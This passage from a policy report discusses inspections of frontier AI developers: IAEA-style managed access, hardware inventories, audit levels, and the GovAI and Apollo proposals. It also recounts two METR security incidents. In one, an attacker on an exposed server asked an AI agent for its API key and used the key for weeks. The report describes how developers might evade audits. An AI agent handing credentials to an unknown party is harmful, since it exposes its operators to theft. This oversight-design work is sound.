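The assessor's notes are harder to deal with. In some medical research, scientists work with patients' records inside a protected system, and other people check the results before release. An AI developer could screen the notes in the same way, but it could then remove embarrassing findings as well as trade secrets. One answer is to deposit an uncensored copy with a third party, who would open it only if the assessor and the developer disagreed about the removals.

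Developers also worry that notes and reports will end up in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer could face the same demand. The agreement can require assessors to tell the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential. Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to be protected from lawsuits over agreed tests and to keep their whistleblower rights.

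Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the visit. The clause might persuade a nervous company to let assessors in, but readers could no longer treat the published reports as typical, because the worst ones might be missing. They recommend guaranteeing publication, with a narrow right for the developer to remove sensitive details.

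The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to inspect facilities whose owners have secrets to protect. During routine inspections, its inspectors go to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and officials from the host country may accompany them. The country must also accept each inspector by name. For more sensitive visits, it can arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment or switching off screens, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

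Restricted access works for nuclear material partly because inspectors can compare quantities. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that each facility submits an itemised list of its material with the type, amount, form and location. The IAEA compares these lists with its own measurements and with outside sources, including news reports and scientific papers. Missing material can reveal a diversion even if nobody saw it leave.

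Inspectors could check most of what an AI developer claims about its compute without reading any training code, using points such as the loading dock, the electricity meters, the cables leaving the cluster and the job scheduler. This would work less well for weights and training data, because someone can copy a file without anything going missing from the inventory. Krawec suggests that developers or data-centre operators file confidential hardware lists, but rates this as difficult at present because no central body can require them.

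### Assessors as a way in

Thieves may target any assessor with access to a developer's secrets. METR (2026) described two incidents. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using a web application that AI had largely written. A flaw silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its key to an AI company's models, and used the key for three weeks.

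The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR regularly ran very large tests, so the heavy usage didn't look suspicious. The AI company had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill on which someone might have noticed it, and the key had no spending limit. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

The second incident came closer to the material developers worry about. In May, attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a route to unpublished test data, including some from private models that should not have been there. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read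 private data. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of keys.

Both incidents support keeping the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. The attackers went after a key on a personal server and data on METR's own systems, and material that an assessor can read only on a company laptop never reaches such places. Assessors working on site could still be bribed or blackmailed, but so could the developer's own employees. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors could be a smaller risk in one respect, because their contracts can delay a move to a competitor, while employees may be able to go straight to one.

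The Commission has the power to switch off a developer's logs, which keeps the developer from learning the test questions but also from knowing whether a tester has copied the weights. The Commission has to consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, but this protects the weights only if those arrangements work. An independent body could keep the log instead and open it only after a suspected theft.

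### Designs for a programme of visits

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ in how much deception they could withstand. At one of the lower levels, an auditor could compare the example developer's list of 40 people with its permission system, but the auditor would need at least the third level to say much about a second training run. If the auditor printed the level on the audit report, readers would know what kind of cheating the auditor might have missed.

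Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research group GovAI, instead list seven matters the two sides must settle in advance: what assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, the terms of access, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. They recommend giving assessors the same access as the developer's own risk assessors, explaining every refusal, and publishing detailed reports at least every three months.

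The last question concerns a problem seen at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors found faults but didn't make managers fix them in time. Under the GovAI proposal, one senior employee would answer for the developer's response, and assessors could take unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The developer would also publish its plans for repairs. The proposal calls for an eventual route to a government body, which would matter most if the board itself supported the decision that worried the assessors. METR's public account of its March test at Anthropic doesn't describe a formal procedure like this.

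GovAI's recommended minimum programme covers the monitoring of AI agents, limits on what they can do, and whether models behave as intended. It leaves the security of model weights for later, so it would not test most of the example developer's declarations.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026), Apollo Research proposed organising visits around specific claims and reporting the results publicly. It has also argued for outside assessments of training runs, in which assessors examine intermediate checkpoints and the developer's response to warning signs. OpenAI likewise considers evaluation reports more useful when they specify which claim the test addresses. Specifying the claim makes it harder for a developer to present a narrow success as proof that its model is safe in general.

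If the developer writes all the claims a visit is organised around, the assessors may miss what it leaves out. The example developer never said it had carried out only one training run, so a visit limited to its declarations would not look for another. The assessors should be able to write down what a reader would assume from the declaration and have the developer confirm or deny it. They can then use GovAI's questions to negotiate the access they need, and Brundage and colleagues' levels to tell readers how far to trust the answer.

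### Whether mandatory inspection is premature

One objection to requiring inspections is that nobody knows how to establish that an advanced model is safe. In an early discussion of outside evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute considered the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe, though it thought they gave companies an important incentive to improve. A law that required a certificate could lock in poor tests and give the public false confidence. According to the Carnegie report, policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later.

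This is a good argument against certificates but a much weaker one against inspections that check facts. An inspector doesn't need a mature science of AI safety to count accelerators, compare a permission list with a personnel file or find out whether a test finished before the release decision. An inspector can also establish whether the developer reported the test score it obtained, even if experts disagree about what the score means.

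Others object to the cost, and to a fixed requirement for every model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies room to decide when they are worthwhile. The developer's engineers have to explain systems and supervise visitors, and an inspection that interrupted training could be very expensive. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the example developer's accelerators cost $4.8 million a day, as much as a resident team of 12 people at $400,000 each would cost for a year. Inspectors should therefore avoid stopping the machines, but even a large team's salaries would be small next to the developer's other expenses.

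The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem than the cost. Few organisations can assess a leading developer's internal systems, and a sudden legal duty could overload them or bring in auditors who don't understand what they are looking at. A government could begin with the largest developers and with checks that need other skills. Accountants can confirm chip purchases with suppliers, electrical engineers can read power meters, and ordinary security auditors can watch an employee try to open the model weights without approval. AI specialists would then be free to examine the evaluations.

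Charnock and colleagues point out that when visits are voluntary, companies that admit inspectors take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid by refusing. A legal requirement would remove the advantage of refusing among the developers it covers. Under the EU's present rules, a developer could still keep officials out of its data centre by building it outside the EU, for example in Texas.
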